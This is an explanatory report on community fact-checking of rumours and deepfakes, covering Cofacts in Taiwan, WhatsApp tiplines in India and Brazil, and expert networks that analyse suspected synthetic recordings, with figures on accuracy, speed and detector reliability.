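- A Cofacts volunteer confirmed that a medical technology was on the market, while MyGoPen established that a particular hospital did not have it.

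The 321 messages also differ from those Cofacts usually gets. About a third of the true-or-false verdicts in the full database are "true", against 5% in this sample. Professional fact-checkers tend to publish checks of false claims. The test leaves out replies labelled "opinion" or "not fact-checkable", which make up about a third of all Cofacts replies.

Seven Taiwanese graduate students also rated 40 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, they found the professional articles somewhat more objective (4.16 against 3.79) and more persuasive (4.14 against 3.83), and the Cofacts replies slightly clearer (4.24 against 4.01). The Cofacts replies were all original research rather than links to professional articles. The students came from a prestigious university, so their ratings are weak evidence of how elderly users such as Lee's 90-year-old grandmother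 would judge the answers.

### Nine accounts

By mid-2021, 1,823 people had answered at least one request on Cofacts, but most had answered only once. One account wrote about 48% of all replies, and eight others wrote another 33%.

| | Most active account | Next eight accounts | Everyone else (1,814) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies written | 29,251 | 19,558 | 11,355 |
| Replies within an hour | 18.5% | 12.1% | 7.5% |
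| Replies after more than a day | 40.6% | 39.0% | 61.0% |
| Answers in the accuracy test | 222 | 75 | 66 |

The last row changes how to interpret the 98.8%, because about 61% of the answers in the accuracy test came from one person and only 66 came from outside the top nine accounts. The result is good evidence that a dedicated amateur can match professionals on this kind of rumour, but much weaker evidence about crowds. The speed result is stronger, because even without the nine accounts Cofacts answered more than 80% of the new requests before the professionals did.

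If participation is still similar, Cofacts could lose half its output when one person stops contributing. Readers also can't assume that many independent people have looked at the evidence, although the word "crowdsourced" suggests it.

The team is still small. Cofacts reports about 250 new messages a week from about 210 people, and fewer than 12 active editors, which is about 21 messages per editor. Chen quotes almost the same figures from April 2025, so Cofacts may not update them often. Lee told Stempeck that a volunteer might write one fact-check a day. At that pace, twelve people would write 84 a week, a third of what comes in, though some messages need only a link to an earlier answer. Neither Chen nor Cofacts' home page gives the size of the backlog.

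Readers far outnumber contributors. In one month in mid-2022, more than 500,000 people visited the website and more than 57,000 used the LINE bot. Many of the website's visitors were probably searching the web for a rumour they had seen, so Cofacts also serves people who never forward anything to it.

Cofacts has difficulty recruiting volunteers. Johnson and Su say that many people at its workshops worry about disinformation but are so afraid of making a mistake that they freeze, doubt themselves and soon burn out. Cofacts runs training and regular editors' meetings, and sometimes rewards outstanding volunteers, though the rewards are small because its budget depends on donations and occasional grants. Chen adds that although Cofacts is open to everyone, its active contributors aren't representative of the public. They tend to be digitally literate people with spare time, and they decide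 which messages get an answer.

### Images, recordings and AI

Cofacts accepts images, audio and video as well as text. Google's Gemini, an AI model, transcribes the words in the file, and the software uses the transcript to look for matches. This can work well for a screenshot, because the words usually stay readable after cropping and compression that would break a C2PA hash. In September 2023 the developers were also testing transcripts that volunteers could correct by hand, according to the minutes of a Cofacts project meeting, *20230913 會議記錄* (2023).

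However, this volunteer arrangement is fragile. On 18 January 2026, according to the project's public chat log (archived by g0v, 2026), a developer noticed that no image or video submitted since the start of the month had a transcript, and concluded that matching was probably broken too. The developer fixed the cause, a few wrongly named settings, 40 minutes after reporting the problem, but it had gone unnoticed for more than two weeks. Six days later the developer was still planning to fill in the missing transcripts, including those for images about tariffs.

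Some audio files have fared worse. In three Cofacts entries, the transcript consists of the developers' instructions to the AI, which tell it to listen to the file from start to end and write down every word. In the first entry, the AI's preliminary analysis then apologises for being unable to see the message. In the third, it advises readers to watch out for phishing, apparently without any information about what was in the recording. If the software relies on such transcripts for matching, it could also treat unrelated recordings as copies of each other.

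A cloned voice and a genuine recording of the same sentence have identical transcripts, so the Cofacts database can link them without giving any hint that one is forged. Chen found no built-in tools on Cofacts for image forensics, reading metadata or detecting AI-generated content. Johnson and Su say that generative AI has made verification exceptionally difficult, but neither they nor Chen describes a procedure for suspected deepfakes. Zhao and Naaman compared only text, so their figures don't show how well Cofacts handles deepfakes.

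According to Cofacts, its developers are building an assistant called Cofacts.ai, in which several AI agents research a claim, check sources and help a volunteer write the reply. Johnson and Su want AI to assist volunteers without replacing them. The assistant could ease the shortage of editors and the fear of making mistakes. It might also help a volunteer find an original video, as Dubawa did with the Tinubu clip, but it would not analyse the audio. If a voice note has no public original and the supposed speaker won't comment, a volunteer may have to settle for "not fact-checkable", the label on about a fifth of Cofacts' replies in 2021.

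## How do WhatsApp tiplines in India and Brazil work, and what do they catch?

At most WhatsApp tiplines, professional fact-checkers do the work that volunteers do at Cofacts. Tiplines in India and Brazil have been good at finding the most widely shared images, often early. But very few WhatsApp users write to one, and in the best data on speed, a new claim waited two or three days for a verdict. Nearly all the evidence dates from 2019 to 2022, before deepfakes were common.

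### From forward to reply

During Brazil's 2022 election, a widely shared video falsely claimed that a vote would not count if the voter pressed "Confirm" too quickly on the voting machine. Apart from greetings and thank-yous, it was the item people sent most often to the tiplines of three Brazilian fact-checking organisations.

Fact-checkers advertise their tipline numbers so that a voter who doubts a video knows where to send it. When she opens a chat, a bot typically replies with a menu that lets her read recent checks or submit something new. She forwards the video, and software looks for the same item among earlier submissions. If fact-checkers have already checked it, the bot immediately sends her their verdict.

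If they haven't, the video joins a queue for a journalist, who decides whether it makes a checkable claim, looks for evidence from government websites, academics or doctors, and writes a verdict. The tipline then sends the verdict to the person who submitted the video. This may take days.

As with the Tinubu voice note, forwarding doesn't break the encryption, because the tipline is another recipient and receives only what she chose to send. The rest of her family group won't see the answer unless she posts it there.

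### How the software recognises a repeat

Tiplines can reply instantly by using claim matching, which links a new submission to an earlier check of the same item. Claim matching can't rely on an ordinary hash, because WhatsApp compresses pictures and people crop them or retype messages.

To match images, researchers and tiplines can use PDQ, a Facebook algorithm that gives each picture a 256-bit fingerprint. The fingerprints of unrelated pictures differ in about half of those bits. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, counted two images as the same if their fingerprints differed in fewer than 31 bits.

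For text, the team used a language model that turns each message into a list of numbers called an embedding. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in Hindi and the other in Malayalam. The team accepted pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

The data came from a tipline that ran during India's 2019 general election. One rumour told voters missing from the electoral roll to ask for a "challenge vote". People submitted it 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages. Reusing one good answer for all of them could have saved a lot of work.

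The team looked closely at 257 claims that had each arrived in at least five wordings, for a total of 9,604 submissions. Software that recognised only exact copies would have left checkers with 2,536 messages to read, nearly ten times the number of claims. But these were the most repeated rumours. Across all 88,662 text messages, matching still left 20,856 separate groups, far more than a small newsroom could check.

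If the matching software misses a match, a checker repeats work, but a false match gives somebody the wrong verdict. An Indian journalist inspected samples from 559 groups and found that 98% were consistent, so false matches were rare. Missed matches were probably more common. In an earlier test on similar data, the software had an F1 score of 0.73 overall and 0.85 for English and Hindi. F1 combines the share of the software's matches that are right with the share of true matches it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

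### India, 2019: most of the popular images

The 2019 tipline, Checkpoint, was a research project by Proto, an Indian media start-up, and its partners, with technical help from WhatsApp. It ran on software from Meedan, a technology non-profit. Between March and June it received 157,995 messages, of which 82,676 were unique. Kazemi and colleagues compared the messages with posts from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed Indian politics, to find what share of the groups' popular content had also reached the tipline.

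- Of the images that people shared 100 or more times in the groups, 67% also reached the tipline.
- Of the text messages shared more than 100 times, 23% did.
- Published fact-checks covered less. Only 12 of 119 widely shared texts matched a claim that Indian fact-checkers had written about in those months.

Kazemi and colleagues suspect that fact-checkers mostly watched open platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, so they missed rumours that lived on WhatsApp.

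The tipline also often received images early. Of the images that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups, about half appeared in the groups first, but around 80% of the most-shared tenth reached the tipline first. Images that reached the tipline first may already have been circulating in groups other than the 5,000 that the researchers monitored.

The team also estimated how much spread an early warning could have prevented. Among items that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups, 38.9% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after somebody had submitted the item to the tipline. These figures are upper limits, because they count shares from when an item was submitted rather than when a checker reached a verdict, and they include items that were true. Stopping those shares would also require software on people's phones that recognises known fakes, a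 form of the client-side scanning that WhatsApp rejects.

The 38.9% figure is also lower than the other figures suggest. If half of the images, and most of the popular ones, reached the tipline first, well over 40% of shares should have come afterwards. The figures can all be right if a few extremely popular images appeared in the groups first, but the study doesn't explain the gap.

These findings call for some caution, partly because Scott Hale, Meedan's director of research, co-authored this study and the two others that supply most of the evidence on tiplines in these countries. The Indian studies disclose the connection and state that the researchers chose their questions and methods independently. The counts are straightforward, but the researchers have an interest in tiplines looking useful.

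### Why public groups are a poor stand-in for private chats

Researchers study public WhatsApp groups because anyone with the link can join, but these groups are not typical of WhatsApp. Indian political parties created thousands of them to promote their agendas, and in 2018 only about one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to one. A rumour about a local hospital might spread through hundreds of family chats without appearing in a public group.

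In the 2019 data, only 25% of the about 23,000 distinct images that people sent to the tipline matched anything in the sampled public groups. Some of the rest must have come from private chats, although others may have come from public groups outside the sample or from another app. The overlap was much higher for popular texts, with 93% of the 257 repeated claims matching at least one group message.

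The 67% figure covers only popular images in political groups, not everything Indians were sharing on WhatsApp. Nobody can calculate the equivalent for private chats, because outsiders can't count what circulates there. Private chats may matter more for persuasion. Deutsche Welle's *Por que Whatsapp virou arma poderosa na campanha eleitoral* (2026), on that year's campaign in Brazil, attributed WhatsApp's political strength to people giving more weight to messages from those they know than to official advertising.

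### India, 2021: slow answers, and many without a verdict

Checkpoint measured what people sent in, but not how well the tiplines answered them. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) examined the replies, using data from Ekta, a consortium of six Indian fact-checking organisations that each ran a tipline. Four states and one union territory voted in spring 2021, while the Delta wave of COVID-19 was overwhelming hospitals. The cleaned dataset had 580 text claims that fact-checkers had dealt with, sent by 451 users.

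The average time from first submission to published answer was 2.92 days. English claims took 2.15 days, Hindi 2.98 and Telugu 3.2. Weighted by the number of claims, the language averages come to about 2.6 days, so the 2.92-day figure may be slightly too high. Checkers finished about 94% of claims within four days, though a few took weeks.

That is slow compared with how quickly people ask. In the 2019 data, half of the submissions about a repeated claim arrived within about five hours on average, and 90% within 128 hours. At the checkers' 2021 pace, more than half of the people asking about a typical popular rumour would have asked before an answer existed. The instant reply mainly helps people who ask late or who see an old rumour when it comes back.

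Many of the answers didn't settle anything either:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False | 105 | 18% |
| Partially false | 33 | 6% |
| True | 58 | 10% |
| Other (out of scope, inconclusive, "please send more") | 384 | 66% |

Some of the "other" messages weren't claims. People asked for the capital of India, complained about a bank that would not accept coins, or sent reminders about earlier requests. Others were rumours that lacked enough detail to check, or that checkers could not confirm or refute from credible sources. Shahi and Hale recommend telling users more clearly what a tipline is for, which should reduce the number of non-claims but won't help much with uncheckable rumours.

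The dataset includes only languages with more than 100 checked tips, which were English, Hindi and Telugu. None of these is the main language of any of the five places that voted. Shahi and Hale call the number of checked tips in languages such as Bengali, Assamese, Tamil and Malayalam negligible. They think that fact-checkers lacked staff who could work in these languages and that speakers may not have known they could use them. Voters in Assam or West Bengal who wanted answers in their own language were therefore poorly served.

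Shahi and Hale infer that each tipline has its own audience, because no user in the data had sent claims to more than one organisation. That is plausible, but only 59 people had sent more than one claim, and the dataset leaves out tips that nobody checked. Someone who sent the same rumour to three tiplines and got an answer from one would appear to have used only that one.

### Brazil, 2022: two ways of asking

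*Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024) covers 49,422 submissions that 14,959 people sent to three fact-checkers' tiplines between September and mid-November 2022. Of the 6,383 people who sent at least two messages, 93% used only one tipline.

Over the same weeks Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, ran its own WhatsApp chatbot. It gave out voting information, and one feature passed questions about the integrity of the election to fact-checkers. This feature received 223,621 submissions, more than four times as many as the tiplines, but they were very different:

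| | Fact-checkers' tiplines | Electoral court's bot |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 49,422 | 223,621 |
| Video | 34% | 7% |
| Images | 23% | 6% |
| Text | 17% | 83% |
| Audio | 3% | 3% |
| Average length of a text | 637 characters | 35 characters |

People forwarded content to the tiplines, but they used the court's bot like a search engine, typing questions into it. This was partly because the bot accepted only text until 21 September. The largest group of messages to the bot, 7,211 in all, were versions of "ballot security", a phrase the bot gave as an example. Another 956 were about "ballot fraud", and thousands more were about where to vote or how to justify not voting.

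The smaller channel was more useful for finding deceptive media, because a checker can examine a forwarded video but can learn from the words "ballot fraud" only that somebody is worried. The two channels also caught mostly different things. Of the 8,389 videos that people sent to either channel, 18% appeared in both, compared with 1% of images and almost no text.

As at Cofacts, a few users sent a large share of the items. Just over half of the tipline users sent only one item, while the most active 5% sent 41% of the unique items. The number of different claims grew almost in a straight line with the number of users, even when the researchers shuffled the order of users 100 times. If the tiplines had already received nearly all the claims in circulation, later users would mostly have sent repeats. Hale and colleagues conclude that more users would bring in more unseen claims. This helps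 discovery, but it also means that a tipline that doubles its audience will roughly double the number of new claims in its queue.

This fits the Indian result. Few items become very popular, and a tipline with a modest number of users catches many of them. Far more rumours reach only a few people, and each new user tends to submit another of these.

### What Twitter and Kwai would have missed

Monitoring open platforms would be easier than building an audience on WhatsApp if the same rumours appeared on both. Hale's team tested whether they did, using 53.8 million Portuguese-language tweets and a collection of clips from Kwai, a short-video app popular in Brazil's poorer regions.

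The overlap with Kwai was small. Of the 320 groups of ten or more matching videos, about half contained only WhatsApp videos and about a third only Kwai videos. These figures probably exaggerate the separation, because the researchers could collect only what Kwai's search returned, and during the study Kwai stopped showing results for the Portuguese words for "ballot boxes" and "elections". By contrast, *Como o WhatsApp se tornou a linha central de transmissão* (Caniato, 2026), *Veja* magazine's report on a July 2026 study by the fact-checking agency Lupa, describes WhatsApp as helping to spread rumours that already circulate on other networks.

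Twitter was harder to compare because the rumours people forwarded on WhatsApp were often much longer than a tweet, which could have only 280 characters. One group of 175 similar messages, alleging that bribery had cost Jair Bolsonaro the presidency, averaged 3,945 characters. The matching software returned so many false matches that the researchers used keywords and manual reading instead, and only for the four largest groups of WhatsApp texts.

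The team found traces of these rumours on Twitter, often in shorter form. A claim that dead people had voted for Lula in certain cities reached a tipline at 00:48 on 4 October, 40 minutes before the first matching tweet in the data. The bribery story reached a tipline on 5 September, and the first matching tweet came on 3 October. The team began collecting tweets only on 20 September, so an earlier one may exist. Four rumours are too few to show that rumours generally appear on WhatsApp first, but they show that a fact-checker who searched Twitter for the WhatsApp text would have found little.

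### Brazil, October 2026

Brazil voted again on 4 October 2026, with run-offs on 25 October, and some of the rumours were familiar. *Election fake news targets electronic voting, study says* (Carvalho, 2026), published in May, reported a Projeto Confia survey which found that more than 45% of false election content in recent cycles had targeted the voting machines. The day before the run-off, Projeto Comprova, a group of collaborating newsrooms, published *O que diz o TSE sobre mensagens que orientam testar a urna* (2026), which set out the official rules in response to messages telling people to test the machine and vote early. Claim matching suits rumours that return every election, since a tipline can reuse an old answer as long as the rules haven't changed.

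People could still send suspicious items over WhatsApp to Senado Verifica, the Brazilian Senate's checking service. It worked with the electoral courts during the campaign and received most of its requests through WhatsApp, according to Senado Notícias' *Senado Verifica reforça combate à desinformação nas eleições de 2026* (2026). WhatsApp said in its guide to the election that it had partnered with the International Fact-Checking Network to make checks available inside the app. It also had a private channel through which the electoral court could report accounts suspected of sending bulk messages. WhatsApp can't read messages, so it acts against accounts rather than content.

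The court's new AI chatbot, ChatVote, answers questions about polling places, biometric registration and the electoral calendar through the court's website and its e-Título voter app (Peduzzi, September 2026, *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações sobre eleições*). It might have satisfied many of the people who typed "place of voting" into the 2022 bot, but it is not a place to forward a suspicious recording.

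These services do not appear to have published submission counts or response times for the 2026 election, so the 2022 figures are still the most recent public measure of how Brazilians use tiplines during a national vote. Outsiders cannot tell whether answers have become faster.

### How few people write in

Tiplines receive very few messages relative to the number of WhatsApp users in each country. India had more than 400 million users at the time of the research. Even if each of Checkpoint's 157,995 messages had come from a different person, only about one user in 2,500 would have written to it over four months.

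Brazil had 148 million internet users aged ten or over in 2021, and 93% of them used messaging apps. The 14,959 people who wrote to the three tiplines in 2022 were about one in 9,000 of those app users. The fact-checking feature on the court's bot was used more, but its users were anonymous, so their number is unknown. If each submission came from a different person, the feature reached about one in 600 app users.

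An official bot that WhatsApp promotes can reach many more people with general information. By WhatsApp's count, the court's chatbot exchanged 20 million messages with almost a million people in 2020 (Brasil de Fato, 2022). Those people were still under 1% of Brazilians who use messaging apps, and most of the messages probably weren't requests for a fact-check.

A tipline's effect extends beyond the people who write in, because fact-checkers also publish their findings and users can pass them on. Shahi and Hale cite research in which people often reshared corrections from someone close to them. But no study has measured the reach of the answer to the "Confirm" video, meaning how many of the people who saw the video later saw the answer. A few thousand attentive users can be enough to discover a popular rumour, but getting the answer back to everyone who heard it is much harder.

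Tiplines have one practical advantage in low-resource settings. Most Brazilians go online only through a phone with a data cap, and mobile operators commonly exempt WhatsApp from the cap. A verdict sent as a WhatsApp message is free to read on such a plan, but opening a link to a website may use up data. The magnifying-glass button that WhatsApp puts beside much-forwarded messages may also use up data, because it opens a web search in the phone's browser.

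### What carries over to deepfakes

None of these studies counted synthetic media. The three images that people sent most often to Checkpoint were cheapfakes: an old government circular taken out of context, a false claim about Pakistani flags at a rally, and doctored screenshots of a television programme. The mix has since changed. Observatório Lupa found that AI-made false content in Brazil rose by 308% from 2024 to 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026).

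The findings about people probably still hold for deepfakes. Checkers can find a popular deepfake through a tipline the same way they found the "Confirm" video, because users can forward a clip they doubt without knowing how it was made. Once checkers reach a verdict, the bot can send it to everyone who forwards the same clip. The small audience and uneven language coverage are also unrelated to AI.

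The findings about speed are less likely to hold for recordings, because the average of nearly three days covers only text, which needs no forensic work. To check a suspicious recording, fact-checkers may have to find the original or consult a specialist, as India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit does with difficult files. Some Brazilian fact-checkers have had similar help from a university laboratory that develops deepfake detectors, according to Pesquisa FAPESP (2026).

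Claim matching could also cause errors that hardly mattered in 2022. Hale and colleagues matched videos with TMK, a Facebook algorithm that compares the pictures and ignores the sound. If someone replaced a politician's voice in a real interview with a clone and left the picture almost untouched, TMK would treat the copy and the original as the same video. Once checkers had debunked the copy, a tipline that relied on such software could tell people that the real interview was fake. Cofacts has the opposite weakness because it matches recordings only by their words. A tipline that compared both could at least send a human any clip whose pictures match an earlier submission but whose words don't.

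Audio made up only 3% of submissions in Brazil in 2022, both to the tiplines and to the court's bot. Few deceptive voice notes may have been circulating, or people who heard a familiar voice may have seen no reason to ask.

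## Can a community network tell whether a recording is synthetic?

A network has a good chance of telling whether a recording is synthetic if its members can find the original footage, or if the file is clean and forensic specialists are willing to help. Its chances are worst with a noisy recording of a private conversation, the kind that tends to leak before elections. Running several detectors helps less than it seems, because they often fail on the same files.

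### Why a recording is harder to check than a claim

Most rumours that reach Cofacts or a tipline are factual claims that volunteers can try to check. If a message reports that a hospital has closed, a volunteer can phone the hospital. A recording of a politician on a private call is harder to check, because perhaps only two people witnessed the call and both may have reasons to lie about it.

A recording can also be faked without AI. Georgian fact-checkers had a leaked call in which a senior cleric, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, seemed to withdraw his support for protesters. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that the fact-checkers wanted to know whether AI had made the recording, whether it was authentic, and whether the cleric was really the speaker. A detector addresses only the first question, so it could miss a human impressionist.

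Recordings of public appearances are easier to check because somebody usually has the original. In late 2025 a clip seemed to show the Indian journalist Ravish Kumar making claims about Operation Sindoor, India's military strikes on Pakistan that May. The Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM found the original news report on Kumar's YouTube channel, and he made no such claims in it. Someone had added a cloned voice to the real footage. Hiya's detector gave the voice an authenticity score of 1 out of 100, but the original was enough to show that the clip was fake.

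Finding the original recording can also help checkers interpret an ambiguous detector score. In January 2026 a video seemed to show Surinder Choudhary, the deputy chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir, calling India's prime minister an agent of Pakistani intelligence. CyberPeace's *Digitally Manipulated Video Misrepresents Surinder Choudhary's Remarks on PM Modi* (2026) reports that a detector rated the voice "partially" AI-generated. A genuine speech cleaned up with AI could get the same rating. The checkers could interpret it because they had found the real media interaction that the pictures came from.

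Fact-checkers seem to rely on originals and sources far more than on software. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* lists 1,995 fakes that checkers identified by verifying the source and 482 that they identified with AI detection tools. The tally covers only fakes that somebody exposed, so it can't show how often each method fails.

A witness can also settle a case, but only if they have no stake in it. On the eve of the November 2024 election in the Indian state of Maharashtra, the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) released audio clips of what it said were two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, arranging to spend stolen bitcoin on the campaign. Ajit Pawar, the state's deputy chief minister, said he recognised the voices. He is Sule's cousin, so he knew her voice well, but he was also the BJP's ally. According to Candid.Technology's *BJP peddles AI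 generated audio clips to defame opposition leaders*, the news site The Wire compared the clips with public interviews and found that none of the voices matched. A detector found substantial evidence of AI in three of the four clips and little in the fourth, probably because it lasted only five seconds. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts also judged the clips likely to be AI-made.

### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

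The Deepfakes Analysis Unit offers this kind of help to the Indian public through a tipline supported by Meta, WhatsApp's owner. According to BestMediaInfo's *MCA's Deepfakes Analysis Unit launches WhatsApp tipline with Meta*, fact-checkers and newsrooms can also submit files.

The process, as Raina described it in 2024, has five steps:

1. A user sends an audio or video file over WhatsApp. A bot guides them, and offers short videos in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu on how to spot synthetic media.
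2. The unit's staff review the file and look for any sign of AI.
3. If they suspect AI, they run the file through several detectors, some from partner companies and some free.
4. If at least three detectors indicate AI, they send the file to outside forensic experts.
5. The unit writes a report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the user, along with any fact-check of the claim by a partner newsroom.

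By August 2024 the unit had reviewed "hundreds" of different files, most of them videos. During the election it saw more real videos with synthetic soundtracks than full deepfakes. The usual targets were politicians, business leaders, actors and news anchors. The unit also referred some cases to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, which banned several users as a result.

The unit was still working with fact-checkers in late 2025, when BOOM asked it to examine clips of two television anchors, Palki Sharma and Shiv Aroor. Tattle, which built the unit's software, reported in *What is the DAU* (March 2026) that it had organised the unit's records into a dataset for public release. The dataset could eventually show what people submit and how often the unit reaches a verdict.

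The unit does not appear to have published its volumes, response times or mix of cases for 2025 or 2026. The nearest figure comes from Alt News, another Indian fact-checker, whose *Year in review* counts 39 AI-generated videos or images that it checked in 2025. That figure depends on what the newsroom chose to investigate, so it doesn't show how many suspicious files people were receiving.

### What the three-tool rule can achieve

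Requiring three detectors to agree works very well under ideal conditions. Suppose the unit runs five detectors, each of which catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real recordings. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one detector's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely.

For a fake, the chance that exactly three of the five detectors flag it is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%, because there are ten ways to choose three detectors from five. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41%, and the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. The chance that at least three flag it is therefore about 94%. For a real recording, replacing 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.9 gives 0.86%. The group misses about 6% of fakes, compared with 20% for a single detector, and raises less than a tenth as many false alarms.

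The result depends on how many detectors the unit runs, which Raina does not specify. A fixed threshold of three is easier to reach when the unit runs more detectors. With three, all of them have to agree, and the rule catches 51% of fakes. With eight, it catches nearly all fakes but wrongly flags 3.8% of real recordings.

Independence is the bigger problem. Compression and background noise remove the faint traces that detectors look for, and they remove them for every detector at once. To see the effect, suppose that three quarters of the files are clean. On these, each detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real recordings. The other quarter are noisy, and each detector flags 35% of the fakes and 34% of the real ones, so it can barely tell them apart. Each detector's average is still exactly 80% and 10%, but the rule now performs much worse:

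| | Fakes with three or more flags | Real recordings with three or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 94% | 0.9% |
| Detectors weak on the same noisy files | 81% | 5.5% |
| The noisy files alone | 24% | 22% |

In this invented example, five detectors now catch hardly more fakes than one. Their false alarms have risen more than sixfold, nearly all of them on noisy recordings. If three detectors flag a noisy recording, that is almost no evidence of whether it is synthetic. A checker who knew only the detectors' average accuracy could not notice the difference.

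At the unit, three flags lead to an expert review rather than a verdict, so the forensic partners can correct a false alarm. The three-tool rule protects less well against missed fakes, because if staff follow it strictly, a fake that only two detectors flag never reaches the experts. This could easily happen. When Poynter (2024) tested four free tools on a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice, only one identified it as probably AI-made, so the robocall would not have reached the experts under this rule.

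Real detectors do fail together to some extent. anlen and Wojciak cite *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a collection of deepfakes that had circulated online, on which both commercial and open-source detectors did poorly. The open-source ones improved significantly after further training on similar material, which suggests they shared a gap in their training data. Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS have since built a dataset of altered news clips and other realistic fakes to help close such gaps, according to Kertai's *Detecting Deepfakes* (2026).

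Detectors don't always fail in the same direction, however. Tattle found some of the unit's files hard to classify because the tools contradicted one another. Such disagreement is frustrating for a checker, but it at least shows her that the file is difficult.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 for cases that local checkers can't resolve. The force takes files from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups and passes them to specialists in media forensics, often sending the same file to several teams. WITNESS puts their findings into plain language. The pilot drew on about 40 academic and commercial experts, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. WITNESS launched a regional version in Brazil ahead of the October 2026 election.

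WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that about 64% of the Force's cases in its first two years were audio recordings, 31% were videos and 5% were images. On the Brazilian tiplines in 2022, audio made up 3% of submissions. Professionals most need help with audio, although the public mostly forwards videos and pictures.

Some of the most advanced detectors gave no reliable result in 36% of the Force's cases, for reasons such as heavy compression or unsuitable training data. In 33% of cases the experts also used other methods, including checking metadata, tracking the accounts that had spread the file, and examining the content themselves. These percentages probably overstate how often detectors fail on ordinary files, because partners send the Force the files they can't resolve themselves. They are a fair guide to how detectors perform on the recordings that matter most in an election.

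WITNESS used these cases, along with interviews with the fact-checkers and experts involved, to write the TRIED benchmark (the letters stand for "Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection"). A benchmark in AI is usually a set of test questions with a score. TRIED is a checklist, which asks whether a detector:

- works on the noisy, compressed files that people actually share
- explains its results and admits its limits
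- is affordable and usable for the people it is meant to serve
- works equally well across languages, skin tones and regions
- receives regular updates and tests
- fits into a wider investigation

For example, a developer should be able to say whether the tool copes with overlapping voices, and whether anyone tested it on real online content before its release. A newsroom could usefully ask the company these questions before paying for a subscription. But the checklist doesn't set a pass mark, and WITNESS does not appear to have published ratings of particular detectors, so a fact-checker choosing one still has to test them herself.

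### Three disputed recordings

#### A leaked conversation in Nigeria

In 2023 the Force examined a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures. The recording was low quality and heavily compressed, with music in the background. The experts ran their detectors but could not reach a conclusion.

The fake Tinubu voice notes were easier for Dubawa to check because it could find the original video. A leaked call usually has no public original to compare it with. After receiving noisy recordings from Nigeria, India and Sudan, some of the Force's teams updated their detectors to cope better with background sound.

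#### Two clips of an Indian minister

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, the BJP's leader in the state of Tamil Nadu, released a poor-quality 26-second recording in which the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. On 25 April Annamalai released a second clip, 56 seconds long and much clearer, in which the minister seemed to praise the BJP. Thiagarajan called the first clip machine-generated and rejected the second as the work of a "blackmail gang".

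Three teams tested both clips for Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023):

| Team | First clip (noisy) | Second clip (clear) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive | Authentic, with 87% confidence from its detector |
| University of Naples Federico II | First part matches his voice, the rest less so, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
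| Reality Defender, a detection company | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

As well as looking for signs of AI, the Naples team collected 50 minutes of clean speech from three of Thiagarajan's public appearances and measured how far each clip departed from his normal voice. This kind of comparison can also expose an impressionist. But it needs a good supply of genuine recordings, which may not exist for someone less prominent than a minister, such as a village councillor.

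The three teams agreed on the clear clip and disagreed on the noisy one, as expected from the calculation above. Thiagarajan's denial of the second clip was probably false. That makes his denial of the first less believable, but it doesn't show that the first clip is genuine, since someone could release a fake and a real recording together.

#### A campaign speech in Ghana

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a video showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the governing party's candidate for vice-president, promising small-scale miners that the government would return their confiscated excavators. Illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers, so the promise caused an uproar. His campaign quickly dismissed the video as doctored.

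Answering that took a lot of work, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), who work for WITNESS and a Ghanaian media group respectively. A sign language interpreter had stood beside the candidate, so the broadcaster GHOne asked two other interpreters to translate the signing, but their translations differed. Journalists then collected videos that people had filmed from several angles, and the candidate's words were the same in all of them. His campaign still insisted that the video was fake, and the newsrooms lacked the equipment and expertise for a forensic analysis, so they went to the Force.

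Four teams examined the footage, and none found evidence of AI. Two used detectors. The teams also relied on the crowd, the interpreter, the different angles, and their knowledge of what AI could do at the time. The candidate's camp didn't respond to the findings.

The best evidence was the matching videos, which the journalists had before any expert got involved. They could have published on that basis, but they felt they needed forensic confirmation because a denial that mentions AI sounds technical, and people expect a technical reply.

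### Proving that a recording is real

Agunwa and Cobbinah report that in a third of the cases that reached the Force in 2024, politicians had tried to discredit authentic content by claiming it was made with AI. As with the Moss clip in Michigan, a detector that finds no sign of AI can't prove that such a recording is authentic.

When other evidence falls short, experts often argue that AI cannot yet produce a recording like the one in question. In 2023, DeepMedia's chief executive thought it would be extremely difficult for any text-to-speech system to produce such convincing English in Thiagarajan's southern Indian accent. In Ghana, the teams noted that AI could not generate a full-body deepfake from several angles with lips, sound and hands perfectly synchronised. These arguments become outdated as AI improves. By the end of 2025, Wojciak and anlen described video models that synchronise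 movement and speech over long scenes, and a fake news anchor discussing Ecuador's referendum that was among the most convincing the Force had seen.

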